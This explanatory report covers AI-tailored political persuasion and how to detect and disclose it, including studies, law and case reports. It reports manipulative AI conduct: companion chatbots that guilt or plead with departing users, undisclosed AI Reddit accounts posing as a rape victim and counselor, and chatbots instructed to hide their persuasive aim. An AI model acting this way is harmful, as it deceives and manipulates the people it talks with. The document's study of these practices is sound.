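Texting is closer to tailoring, because the chatbot answers each voter separately. Vector Political told NPR in July that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every 100 texts. Another firm, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was about halfway to its goal of 100 for 2026. A Democratic candidate in West Virginia who described himself as "pretty against AI" also used chatbots to text voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

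He told CBS that he wanted voters to feel heard. The firms also stress listening, and their chatbots record what each voter cares about for campaigns to use in later messages. Those records could eventually be a better basis for tailoring than party registration, since they contain the voter's own words and some clues to her mood. There is no public evidence that campaigns have used them to choose an emotional tone.

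There is much less evidence of any effect. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that after heavy losses, Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. James Talarico, one of the candidates shown most often in deepfakes, won his Senate race in Texas. These results don't show whether the AI advertisements worked, because Republicans might have lost by more or by less without them. Finding out would take an experiment in which some randomly chosen areas didn't get the advertisements.

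Tadepalli tries to get around this by comparing the results with the polls. If AI advertisements had persuaded many voters, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, because they bought most of the advertisements. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This makes a large late swing caused by AI unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and a larger error in the other direction could hide a one-point gain for Republicans. The polls would also have already included anyone the advertisements persuaded early in the campaign.

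Foreign influence operations have also used language models heavily, with little visible success. In 2024, OpenAI began publishing reports on operations that used its models, including ones from Russia, China and Iran. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Tadepalli adds that many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, and doubts that they convinced anyone.

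These cases may not be typical. Clumsy operations are easier to catch, so successful ones are less likely to appear in reports. A post can also influence people who never reply to it or share it. Before the midterms, Willer thought foreign or domestic groups might flood social media with AI-written messages to deepen political divisions. Low engagement with a few known operations doesn't rule this out, but no one has shown that such a flood changed people's views.

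Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives this lack of visible effects more weight than the laboratory results and ranks current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader. The most striking counterexample is a covert Reddit experiment in which AI accounts changed more minds than almost any human user, but the people they argued with had posted their opinions to invite counterarguments.

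## Detecting tailored messages

A voter who receives the angry leaflet about lead pipes can't tell from its text whether the campaign chose that tone for her. Every household in the county may have received the same leaflet, or her neighbor may have received the hopeful one. Tailoring is a difference between the messages people receive, so detecting it takes many messages and data on who received each one.

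### What readers can learn to notice

A reader can at least ask whether a message suits her unusually well. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can learn to do this. In the first experiment, 284 women in the UK judged whether each of ten beauty advertisements was aimed at people with their personality. Five were aimed at extraverts ("Love the spotlight") and five at introverts. About half the women had first completed a questionnaire on extraversion and learned how they compared with other people. This group was right 90 percent of the time. The control group, which had answered questions about technology instead, was right 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

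A second experiment, with 544 people, tested parts of this training. People who completed the extraversion questionnaire without seeing their results were right 83 percent of the time. Those who only read a description of extraversion were right 72 percent of the time, about the same as the control groups (67 and 70 percent). Knowing which trait the advertisers used was therefore not enough unless people also thought about where they stood on it.

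This task was easier than spotting tailoring in real life, because participants knew that the advertisements targeted different personalities and none was generic. The right answer also depended only on whether an advertisement suited the reader, so an extravert would give the same answer after seeing "Love the spotlight" on a billboard that every passer-by saw.

The training might also help less with partisan tone. Most people already know which party they prefer, so they learn little from a questionnaire. Their difficulty is recognizing the tone. In the role-play experiment, having GPT-4 write as a partisan barely changed readers' guesses about the writer's party.

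Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues didn't measure whether people who spot a targeted advertisement are less persuaded by it. Carrella and colleagues came closer to testing this by warning people directly. They showed each participant the text of 15 real British political advertisements. Five didn't match the participant's openness to experience, five matched it, and five matched it and came with a pop-up warning. The pop-up said that the advertisement seemed "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and was probably a result of microtargeting. The table shows average persuasiveness ratings on a five-point scale.

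| Participants | Unmatched | Matched | Matched, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 666 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| 432 | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| 669 | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

By these averages, the warning removed about a tenth of the advantage of matching in the first study, a fifth in the second and two fifths in the third. Only the last reduction was statistically significant, and only barely. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warnings had practically no effect, but they counted any effect up to 0.126 points as negligible, and that is more than half of the advantage. The results are better evidence that warnings leave most of the advantage in place than that they do nothing. The researchers suggest that some people may even have taken the pop-up as confirmation that the advertisement was right for them.

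Teaching people how language models work is a newer approach. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had some of their 274 American participants play a game as a model in training. These players predicted words, imitated sample answers, chose the replies that would earn a reward, and saw how models use emotional appeals and personalization. The other participants watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked with a GPT-4o chatbot that adapted its messages to their demographic traits. It asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or steered them toward a particular hotel.

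The game reduced the odds that the chatbot succeeded by 42 percent (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 65). A chatbot that would otherwise have persuaded half of the people it talked to would persuade about 37 percent. The chatbot's success rate was lower in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so the game may have made people warier of it in general without making them better at noticing tailored messages. The researchers didn't test whether people noticed the tailoring.

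General wariness doesn't always protect people. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in which an advance warning lowered trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article.

### What software can label

A program can process far more messages than a person can, but it usually classifies each one separately. Many studies keep only an emotion classifier's highest score for each text, as *Going Negative Online?* (2019) did for political advertisements on Google. An advertisement that scores 0.41 for anger and 0.40 for hope would count as angry, and the data would omit its score for hope.

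The results also depend on what the program reads. In that study, joy was the main emotion in 47 percent of image advertisements but in less than 1 percent of text advertisements, while anger was the main emotion in 2 to 3 percent of both. An auditor who read only the text could miss most of the joy in the advertisements.

Other programs look for persuasion itself. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, asked four language models whether texts contained persuasion. Some texts were by people, and others were AI versions of them. They measured accuracy with the F1 score,

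$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged texts that really are persuasive and $R$ is the share of persuasive texts that the program flags. The table gives the range across the four detectors for English texts.

| Source of the original texts | Written by people | AI rewrite, told to be subtle | AI text written freely from a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.74–0.76 | 0.40–0.65 | 0.81–0.90 |
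| Diplomats' and officials' posts on X | 0.75–0.76 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.77–0.87 |
| Reddit arguments | 0.62–0.67 | 0.49–0.63 | 0.68–0.71 |

These scores make the detectors look better than they are. Half of the texts in each test were persuasive, so a program that flagged every text would have $P = 0.5$ and $R = 1$, for an F1 score of 0.67. No detector beat that score on the subtle rewrites, and on people's Reddit arguments the detectors only roughly matched it. A campaign that wanted to avoid detection could ask its model to be subtle.

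Predicting whether a text will persuade is a different task. In *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025), Hoang, Ransom and colleagues gave language models two replies to the same Reddit post, one of which had changed the poster's mind. The models picked the persuasive reply 57 to 65 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to as much as 83 percent when the models rated each reply on qualities such as interest and positivity and a second program combined the ratings. This method could help a campaign choose its messages, but it can't show who received them.

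Detecting or labeling AI authorship doesn't reveal whether a message was tailored either. Modzelewski and colleagues found that AI-written persuasion uses more varied vocabulary than human persuasion, repeats itself less, and contains fewer words like "the" and "of". These differences are clues to whether AI wrote a text, but a campaign can send everyone the same AI-written leaflet, or have a person write a different one for each party's supporters.

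The software behind the warnings in Carrella and colleagues' experiments comes closer to detecting tailoring, because it compares the personality a message is estimated to appeal to with the reader's. To use it, readers have to hand over the kind of data that makes tailoring possible. It can also raise false alarms. If an advertisement suits 30 percent of people and goes to everyone, the program could warn those 30 percent that they had been targeted. To avoid this, it would need data on what everyone else received.

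### Comparing what different audiences receive

In an invented example, an auditor collects 1,000 messages sent to each party's voters, and a classifier finds anger in 40 percent of those sent to Party A's voters and 22 percent of those sent to Party B's. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 points in samples this large, so the 18-point gap is real, but it may not be emotional tailoring.

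The messages may have been about different topics. Say that half of all messages about crime are angry and a tenth of those about schools, whoever receives them. If 75 percent of the messages to Party A's voters are about crime, and 30 percent of those to Party B's, the shares of angry messages are

$$0.75 \times 50 + 0.25 \times 10 = 40 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.30 \times 50 + 0.70 \times 10 = 22.$$

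In that case, the whole gap comes from the campaigns choosing topics to suit their audiences, not from adjusting their tone. To check this, the auditor should compare crime messages with other crime messages and school messages with other school messages.

The sender could also explain the gap. Party A's committee may write angrily to everyone but send most of its messages to its own supporters. Timing could explain it too, if more of the messages to Party A's voters went out just after a scandal or in the last week before the election. If a gap remains between messages from the same sender, on the same topic, in the same week, tailoring becomes a much better explanation.

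The usual source for such comparisons in the United States is Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of political ads on Facebook and Instagram. It lists each ad's text, who paid for it, roughly how much they spent, roughly how many views it got, and the audience's breakdown by age, gender and state. In a bachelor's thesis, *A Case for Regulating Political Microtargeting*, Davis (2025) used the library to study 120,712 ads from the last two months of the 2024 presidential campaign. Davis used GPT-4o to assign each ad one of five tones and one of 15 themes based on its caption.

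The Harris campaign's captions were angry in 20.5 percent of views in swing states and 6.9 percent elsewhere. For fear, the figures were 17.5 and 4.6 percent. The themes also differed. Democracy was the theme of 25.3 percent of swing-state views and 7.2 percent of views elsewhere, and the economy was the theme of 18.2 and 2.3 percent. In the other states, more of the advertisements were about the candidates, probably to raise money. Davis doesn't compare tone within each theme, so the difference in anger could come from the difference in themes, as in the invented example.

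The thesis also reports inconsistent numbers, which makes its figures on tone unreliable even as a description of what people saw. It puts views of the Harris campaign's advertisements at 2.3 billion in one table and 4.2 billion in another. It also reports that 97 percent of the Trump campaign's views among people aged 45 to 64 were of fearful captions. That age group accounted for about 40 percent of the campaign's views, so at least 39 percent of all its views would have to be of fearful captions, but the share in the state figures is 13.4 percent or less.

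Davis's best evidence of tailoring comes from two advertisements by one Republican-aligned group, the Future Coalition PAC. In late September 2024, it showed people in Michigan an advertisement thanking Kamala Harris for standing with Israel, while telling people in Pennsylvania that she was secretly campaigning on pro-Palestinian beliefs. Michigan has the most Arab American voters of any swing state, and Pennsylvania has the highest proportion of Jewish voters. The sender, topic and timing were the same, so tailoring is by far the most likely explanation. But the group changed its claim about Harris, which is easier to spot than a change of tone.

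Controlling for topic is harder with thousands of advertisements. Brady and Islam (2025), in *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs*, trained several programs to label the topics of individual Meta advertisements, and even the most accurate matched human labels on only 60 percent of a sample. If an auditor sorted messages with such a program, many crime messages would be grouped with school messages, and some of the difference due to topic would still look like a difference in tone.

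Brady and Islam also stress that the archive records who saw an advertisement, not whom the advertiser wanted to reach. Meta's system learns who responds to an advertisement and shows it to more people like them. It could therefore show an angry advertisement meant for everyone more often to the party whose voters click on it. The archive includes some targeting choices, but according to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024), it pools them by advertiser and week. If an advertiser ran two advertisements and targeted both fans of NPR and fans of *Duck Dynasty*, the archive doesn't show whether each group got its own advertisement or both got the same one.

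Audience data for Meta advertisements covers only age, gender and state, not party, so an auditor can't tell whether an advertisement shown in a Republican state reached Republicans there. *Paid Voices vs. Public Feeds* (2026) still found that Republican-leaning audiences saw more climate advertisements that framed climate change as a crisis, while Democratic-leaning audiences saw more about solutions. This may be an appeal to fear for one side and hope for the other, but the two frames also make different arguments.

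Data from users can fill this gap. For *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, 10,441 Americans let a program record the advertisements they saw during the six weeks before the 2016 election. Young Mie Kim, who led the study, told The Badger Herald that participants also answered weekly surveys about their ideology and preferred candidate. Her team could combine the two to work out which kinds of people received which advertisements. They found that people in counties with a nonwhite majority received ten times as many advertisements discouraging them from voting. Researchers could use the same method to compare the anger in messages that Democrats and Republicans receive from one sender about one topic, though collecting enough messages would take many volunteers.

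### Private conversations

None of these methods works well for chatbots. A user can't see anyone else's conversation, and a reply that suits her may simply be a good answer to what she wrote. In the eight-week experiment, a hidden instruction to persuade made people only slightly more suspicious of their chatbot. Software can label a reply as angry, but the label doesn't show what the chatbot would have written to someone else. Auditors have no public archive of conversations to search. They can run a paired-prompt audit with invented users, but the audit could miss tailoring based on months of a real user's chats.

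The company that runs the chatbot has most of the missing data. Its logs can include the replies, any hidden instructions, and whatever users revealed about their politics. An analyst could take questions on one subject from the same week and compare the anger in replies to Democrats and Republicans. The analyst would have to account for the user's own tone, since an angry question may get an angry answer whatever the user's party. To separate the effect of party from the effect of tone, the company could rerun the logged conversations with only the mention of party changed. A hidden instruction to sound angry when replying to Republicans would be more direct evidence.

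Companies can already search conversations for political subjects, as Anthropic did to count how often Americans discuss elections with Claude. None seems to have published a comparison of its chatbot's tone by users' party. A company that tailors its chatbot's tone has little reason to publish one, so outside auditors would need access to the logs, which contain private conversations. Users could instead donate their own conversations, as Kim's participants did with advertisements. Auditors could then compare the replies, but they still couldn't see the chatbot's hidden instructions.

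## Disclosure: an AI label compared with a statement of purpose

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a campaign has tailored a message, but the campaign always knows. Lawmakers can therefore require the sender to inform readers, using an AI-identity label to disclose that they are dealing with an AI or AI-made content, or an intent disclosure to explain what the system is trying to persuade them of and how. European law now requires AI-identity labels on most chatbots, but in a 2026 experiment only an intent disclosure made a chatbot much less persuasive.

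### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They picked policies on which chatbots had been especially persuasive in the Levers study. They gave a GPT-5.6 model that study's fact-based instructions, which also told it to hide its aim, and presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign for the policy. People exchanged two to six rounds of messages and rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

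Everyone talked with the same chatbot, and only the notices around the chat window differed. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their conversation partner was an AI chatbot and not a person, which a banner repeated during the chat. The last group saw the same card with added text saying that the chatbot was instructed to change their opinion. The text named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions. It also said that the chatbot would use facts and expert opinions, and that it was instructed not to admit that it was trying to persuade them.

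| Notice | Average movement toward the chatbot's position (points) | People who openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 7.1% |
| AI-identity label | 13.1 | 7.5% |
| Label plus purpose and instructions | 6.3 | 15.5% |

After adjusting for people's starting views, the researchers estimate that the intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). They estimate that it reduced persuasion on all 60 policies.

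To find out whether the label really made little difference, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. They decided in advance that this meant 3.7 points in either direction. The estimated effect of the label was 0.06 points, with a standard error of 1.23, so its distances from the two limits, in standard errors, were

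$$\frac{0.06+3.7}{1.23}\approx 3.1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{3.7-0.06}{1.23}\approx 3.0.$$

Both distances are well above 1.64, the minimum needed to rule out a limit at the usual 5 percent level. This is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval, from −2.0 to 2.1 points, lies inside the limits.

The label could still have reduced persuasion by as much as 2 points. That is small compared with the effect of the intent disclosure, but more than four times the 0.43 points that personal information added in the Levers study. The experiment therefore can't show whether a label would cancel out the benefit of tailoring.

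### Why the purpose mattered more than the label

The AI-identity label gave people almost no new information. Among those who did not see it, 98 percent said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot, and 29.5 percent wrongly remembered seeing an AI label.

The intent disclosure raised people's persuasion knowledge (their awareness that someone is trying to influence them and by what tactic) by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the label alone. People also silently argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder toward the chatbot, but they were not detectably angrier. This suggests that they resisted because they were thinking critically, not because the notice had annoyed them. But the researchers measured these reactions after measuring opinions, so the results can't show that greater awareness caused the smaller change in opinion.

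The results also don't show which part of the notice worked. Learning that the chatbot had instructions to hide its purpose may have mattered most, because such instructions make the campaign look dishonest. A campaign that openly stated its purpose would have no reason to give them, so it might lose less than half of its chatbot's effect. Some participants may also have reported less change than they felt, because the notice had just told them that someone wanted to change their minds.

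Participants saw the notice in only one conversation, and people who see it every day may stop reading it. The notice was also always true in the experiment, but a real campaign could describe a chatbot built to win votes as one that "answers questions about the candidate". This is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

This chatbot was instructed to favor logical argument over emotional appeals, and it didn't match its tone to anyone's party. Carrella and colleagues ran the closest test of disclosing tailored style, and their pop-up warnings left most of the advantage of matched advertisements in place. One reason for the difference may be that people already know a political advertisement is trying to persuade them, whereas a chatbot can look like a neutral source of information. If so, a statement of purpose would have less effect on an email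 from a named campaign than it had on this chatbot.

### Labels on written messages

Readers recognize a chatbot more easily than AI-written text, so a label on an email or leaflet might tell them something new. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested authorship labels on 1,601 Americans. Each person read a GPT-4o message in favor of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

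The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Messages with the AI label raised it by 0.11 points more than unlabeled messages (95 percent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and by 1.04 points less than messages credited to a human (−2.89 to 0.80). Neither difference is statistically significant.

The AI label raised the share of readers who thought an AI had written the message from 31 percent without a label to about 95 percent, but it didn't detectably change how much the message persuaded them. This is better evidence than the chatbot experiment that people don't much mind taking an argument from an AI, although older readers reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one.

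Noels and colleagues describe a study in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one. In another study they describe, the label made little difference to ratings of messages matched to the reader's personality. The second result hints that labels would not protect readers from tailored messages, but ratings are a poor guide to whether people change their opinions.

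The GPT-4o messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement, which readers may accept from anyone. Gallegos and colleagues suspect that a label would do more harm to messages that sound personal or human. A label might weaken an angry message, for example, because a reader who knows that a program wrote "That is a disgrace" may find the anger fake. Nobody seems to have tested an AI label on messages written in a party's tone.

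### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which sets its transparency rules, has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act that summer, but the law firm Cobalt notes that it left this date unchanged. According to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026), it deferred only certain obligations, mainly the duty to mark AI output, which companies could delay until 2 December for systems already on the market.

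The article places duties on both the makers and the users of AI systems:

- Companies that make chatbots must design them to tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Companies that make systems for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognize it as AI-made.
- Organizations that use AI to recognize people's emotions must tell the people concerned.
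- Organizations that use AI to write text informing the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The duty on emotion recognition covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as facial images, under the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. The duty would probably apply to a chatbot that guesses a user's mood from her heart rate, but not to one that guesses it from her messages.

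Article 50 does not require a sender to reveal that it tailored a message or what it wants the message to achieve. Another article of the Act bans some manipulative techniques.

*Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), on political advertising, comes much closer. According to the European Commission, it has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Each advertisement must carry a label that says it is political, names its sponsor, and says whether the sponsor targeted it. A longer notice must give details such as the cost.

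If a campaign uses personal data to decide who receives an online advertisement, it must also name the groups it targeted and the kinds of data it used, give its reasons for choosing them, and say how it used AI in the targeting. These disclosures cover how the campaign chose the recipients, but not how it wrote the message. The campaign could truthfully state that an advertisement was for women under 30 in Lyon without mentioning that it was angrier than the version for older people.

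The regulation also restricts the targeting itself. A campaign may use only data that it collected directly from the person, and only if she has explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, it may not profile people using sensitive data, which includes political opinions, religion and ethnic origin. Under the regulation's preamble, this covers guesses, so a campaign that infers from a woman's reading habits that she is on the left has used sensitive data, even if the guess is wrong. Tailoring a message to a reader's party usually depends on such a guess, so in online political advertising the EU mostly bans the practice instead of requiring campaigns to disclose it.

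*Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, an encyclopedia entry on the regulation, reports that Google and Meta responded to it by ending political advertising on their services in the EU. Voters there now see fewer paid political advertisements, but fewer of the new notices too. Campaigns may put more effort into email and unpaid posts, where fewer of the rules apply.

### What American law requires

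American rules on AI in politics come mainly from the states, and they cover undisclosed bots and AI-generated media. California's 2018 bot law prohibits using a bot to deceive people online about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. A campaign can comply by disclosing the bot. California and Michigan also require labels on some political advertisements with AI-generated pictures, sound or video, and many other states restrict deepfakes of candidates.

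None of these laws requires a campaign to say that it tailored a message, and no other state's law seems to either. Gallegos and colleagues mention two federal labeling bills from 2023, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act. Both concerned whether content was AI-generated, and Congress passed neither.

Older federal election rules require a political committee to identify itself when it sends more than 500 substantially similar emails. Lawmakers wrote that test for mass mailings, and it may be hard to apply when a model writes a different email for every voter.

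### One tailored email under each rule

Suppose a campaign has a model rewrite its email about lead pipes in two tones. It sends the angry version to people it believes support one party and the hopeful version to people it believes support the other. Both versions carry the campaign's name. The table shows what a reader would learn under each rule, applying the European rules to a reader in the EU and the American rules to one in the United States.

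| Rule | Would it apply? | What the reader would learn |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: chatbots and agents | Only if an AI agent sends the email itself | That an AI sent it, and for whom |
| AI Act: marks for software | Probably, unless a change of tone counts as leaving the meaning alone | Nothing, unless she has software that reads the mark |
| AI Act: published text | Doubtful, and not if staff check every version | That AI wrote it |
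| EU advertising rules: labels | Only if the campaign pays another firm to prepare or send it | That it is a political advertisement, who sponsored it, and whether they targeted it |
| EU advertising rules: targeting | Yes | The groups and kinds of data used, if the targeting is legal |
| California's bot law | Only if the campaign uses a bot and deceives people about it | That a bot sent it |
| State laws on AI in political advertisements | Usually not, because the email is plain text | Nothing |

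No rule would require the campaign to tell the recipient that its email had an angry tone because of her presumed party, or that other people had received a hopeful version. The closest is the EU's targeting rule, which would normally forbid the campaign from sorting people by presumed party.

The AI Act's rule on published text weakens as tailoring becomes finer. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a text counts as published if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, but private correspondence doesn't count. An email sent to 50,000 voters in two versions might qualify, but 50,000 different emails, each sent to one voter, probably wouldn't.

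If the rule does apply, the campaign can avoid the label by having someone with relevant knowledge check the facts and approve every version of the text. Under the guidelines, this exception lapses if an AI reformulates a text after approval, so a campaign can't approve one email and then let a model produce thousands of unlabelled variants. Checking two versions takes minutes, but checking a separate email for each voter would cost far more than writing them. This may be the Act's strongest practical limit on mass tailoring, although a campaign could skip the checks by accepting the label, which seems to do it little harm.

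The AI Act doesn't require the maker of an AI system to put a software mark on output that leaves the meaning of the user's text substantially unchanged. A rewrite that changes only the emotional tone, which is the purest form of emotional tailoring, might qualify for this exception and carry no mark.

Under the advertising regulation, a campaign that does all the work itself is exempt from the labeling rules but not the targeting rules. Parties can still send newsletters to their members and subscribers without meeting the targeting conditions, unless they use personal data to choose which message each subscriber receives. Using such data to send the angry version to some subscribers and the hopeful one to others would bring the newsletter back under the targeting rules.

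### Objections to wider disclosure

One objection to requiring intent disclosures is that they compel political speech, which courts protect more strongly than most other speech. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes, partly because the label it required on parodies would have filled the entire screen in one video. Requiring campaigns to publish a chatbot's full instructions would also reveal their strategy to opponents, and no law makes them publish the notes they give to human canvassers.

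Election law already requires campaigns to say who paid for an advertisement, and adding a sentence about its purpose would be a much smaller burden than a ban. The EU regulation similarly requires information about political advertisements without regulating their content. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people both a statement of purpose and the instructions, so it isn't yet clear whether one sentence would be enough.

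Another objection is that people ignore notices they see too often. The Commission warns of this "banner blindness" in its guidelines and says one prominent notice at the start of an interaction is usually enough. This is a good reason not to add notices that tell people what they already know. A disclosure of intent on a campaign email would often be such a notice, because the reader already knows the campaign wants her vote.

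The recipient of a tailored campaign email doesn't know that her neighbor received a different version. A more useful notice would include this fact and links to the other versions, so she could compare them without the campaign having to describe its motives. It would also give auditors the comparison they need to detect tailoring. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a notice would change how much the email persuades her.

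The most serious objection is that disclosure puts honest campaigns at a disadvantage. In the chatbot experiment, people who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, although the campaign had used the same chatbot on everyone. A campaign that tells the truth could therefore lose half of its chatbot's effect and some of its reputation, while a rival that lies loses neither. Even a health agency that used a chatbot to correct a dangerous myth might change fewer minds if it had to announce its purpose.

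Complying with the rules is expensive too. Pulse Z, a European news site, reports that the EU's consent rules make it nearly impossible in practice to build a legal database of potential voters. Large parties can afford lawyers and consent systems more easily than a group campaigning about one town's water pipes can.

Audits would reduce the advantage of lying. The EU regulation already lets researchers and journalists ask a campaign, free of charge, how it targeted its online advertisements. A similar rule could make campaigns keep their chatbots' instructions and every version of a message on file. This would burden honest campaigns less than a notice on every message, and it would make false notices riskier. It wouldn't help a reader resist a message as she reads it, because she wouldn't see the file.

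## When tailoring becomes manipulation

Even if a campaign disclosed everything about a tailored message, people could still disagree about whether it was manipulative. Two cases from 2025 help with that question because they are so different. Companion chatbots openly pleaded with people who were trying to leave. On Reddit, AI accounts offered arguments to people who had asked for them, but the accounts hid that they were AI.

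### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots that act as friends or partners. Most earn money from subscriptions, add-ons or advertisements, so they benefit when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what these chatbots do when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers classified the chatbot's reply.

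On five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies used some emotional tactic to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. Most often, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Some chatbots implied that being left would hurt them, and a few role-played holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, used none of these tactics, so a companion app can work without them. In three other sets of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in only 12 to 23 percent of them.

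To measure whether the reply to a farewell keeps people in the conversation, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, choose a farewell, and receive one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read such an exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed (seconds) | Further messages sent | Would stop using the app (0–100) |
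|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye did, but not because people enjoyed them. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words but not the extra time, which suggests that some people stayed just long enough to rebuke the chatbot. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" tactic. Guilt did not explain why people stayed, although several replies seem designed to cause it. The evidence about feelings is weaker than the evidence about staying, because people rated their feelings after the conversation ended.

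The extra messages also make people seem more engaged than they were. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, while others wrote things like "Are you threatening me?"

The most effective reply caused no detectable backlash, so a company that monitored only complaints would probably keep it. These participants had used their companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so people who had used one for months might react differently.

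### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

Users of r/ChangeMyView post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the forum. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

The team's unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes randomly assigning each post to one of three kinds of comment. For generic comments, the models saw only the post. For personalized ones, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had previously won deltas, to match the forum's style. In every case,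 the system generated 16 candidate comments, had a model choose one, and posted it after a delay.

| Kind of comment | Share that earned a delta (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% (13–25) |
| Generic | 16.8% (12–23) |
| In the forum's style | 9.0% (5–14) |
| Human comments | 2.7% (2–3) |

The tailoring premium was 1.2 percentage points. The analysis covers 478 of the original 1,061 posts, because the team excluded those that were later deleted. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 95 percent interval for the premium runs from roughly −7 to 10 points, so the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit or a loss. Comments written to sound like the community did worse than generic ones, but they came from a different model, which may have been worse at arguing.

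The comparison with people probably favors the AI, because the human figure includes every hasty reply on the forum, while each AI comment was chosen over 15 others.

The forum bans AI comments, and its moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

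That defense has some force, because people on this forum ask strangers to argue with them, and an experiment that discloses its bots can't measure how well hidden bots persuade. But it doesn't justify the invented identities. The experiment compared generic, personalized and community-style comments, and none of those comparisons required a bot to pose as a rape victim. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Others worried about the forum, which depends on people believing that they are talking to other people.

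The university's ethics committee had warned the team beforehand that the study was "exceptionally challenging", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and obey the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding.

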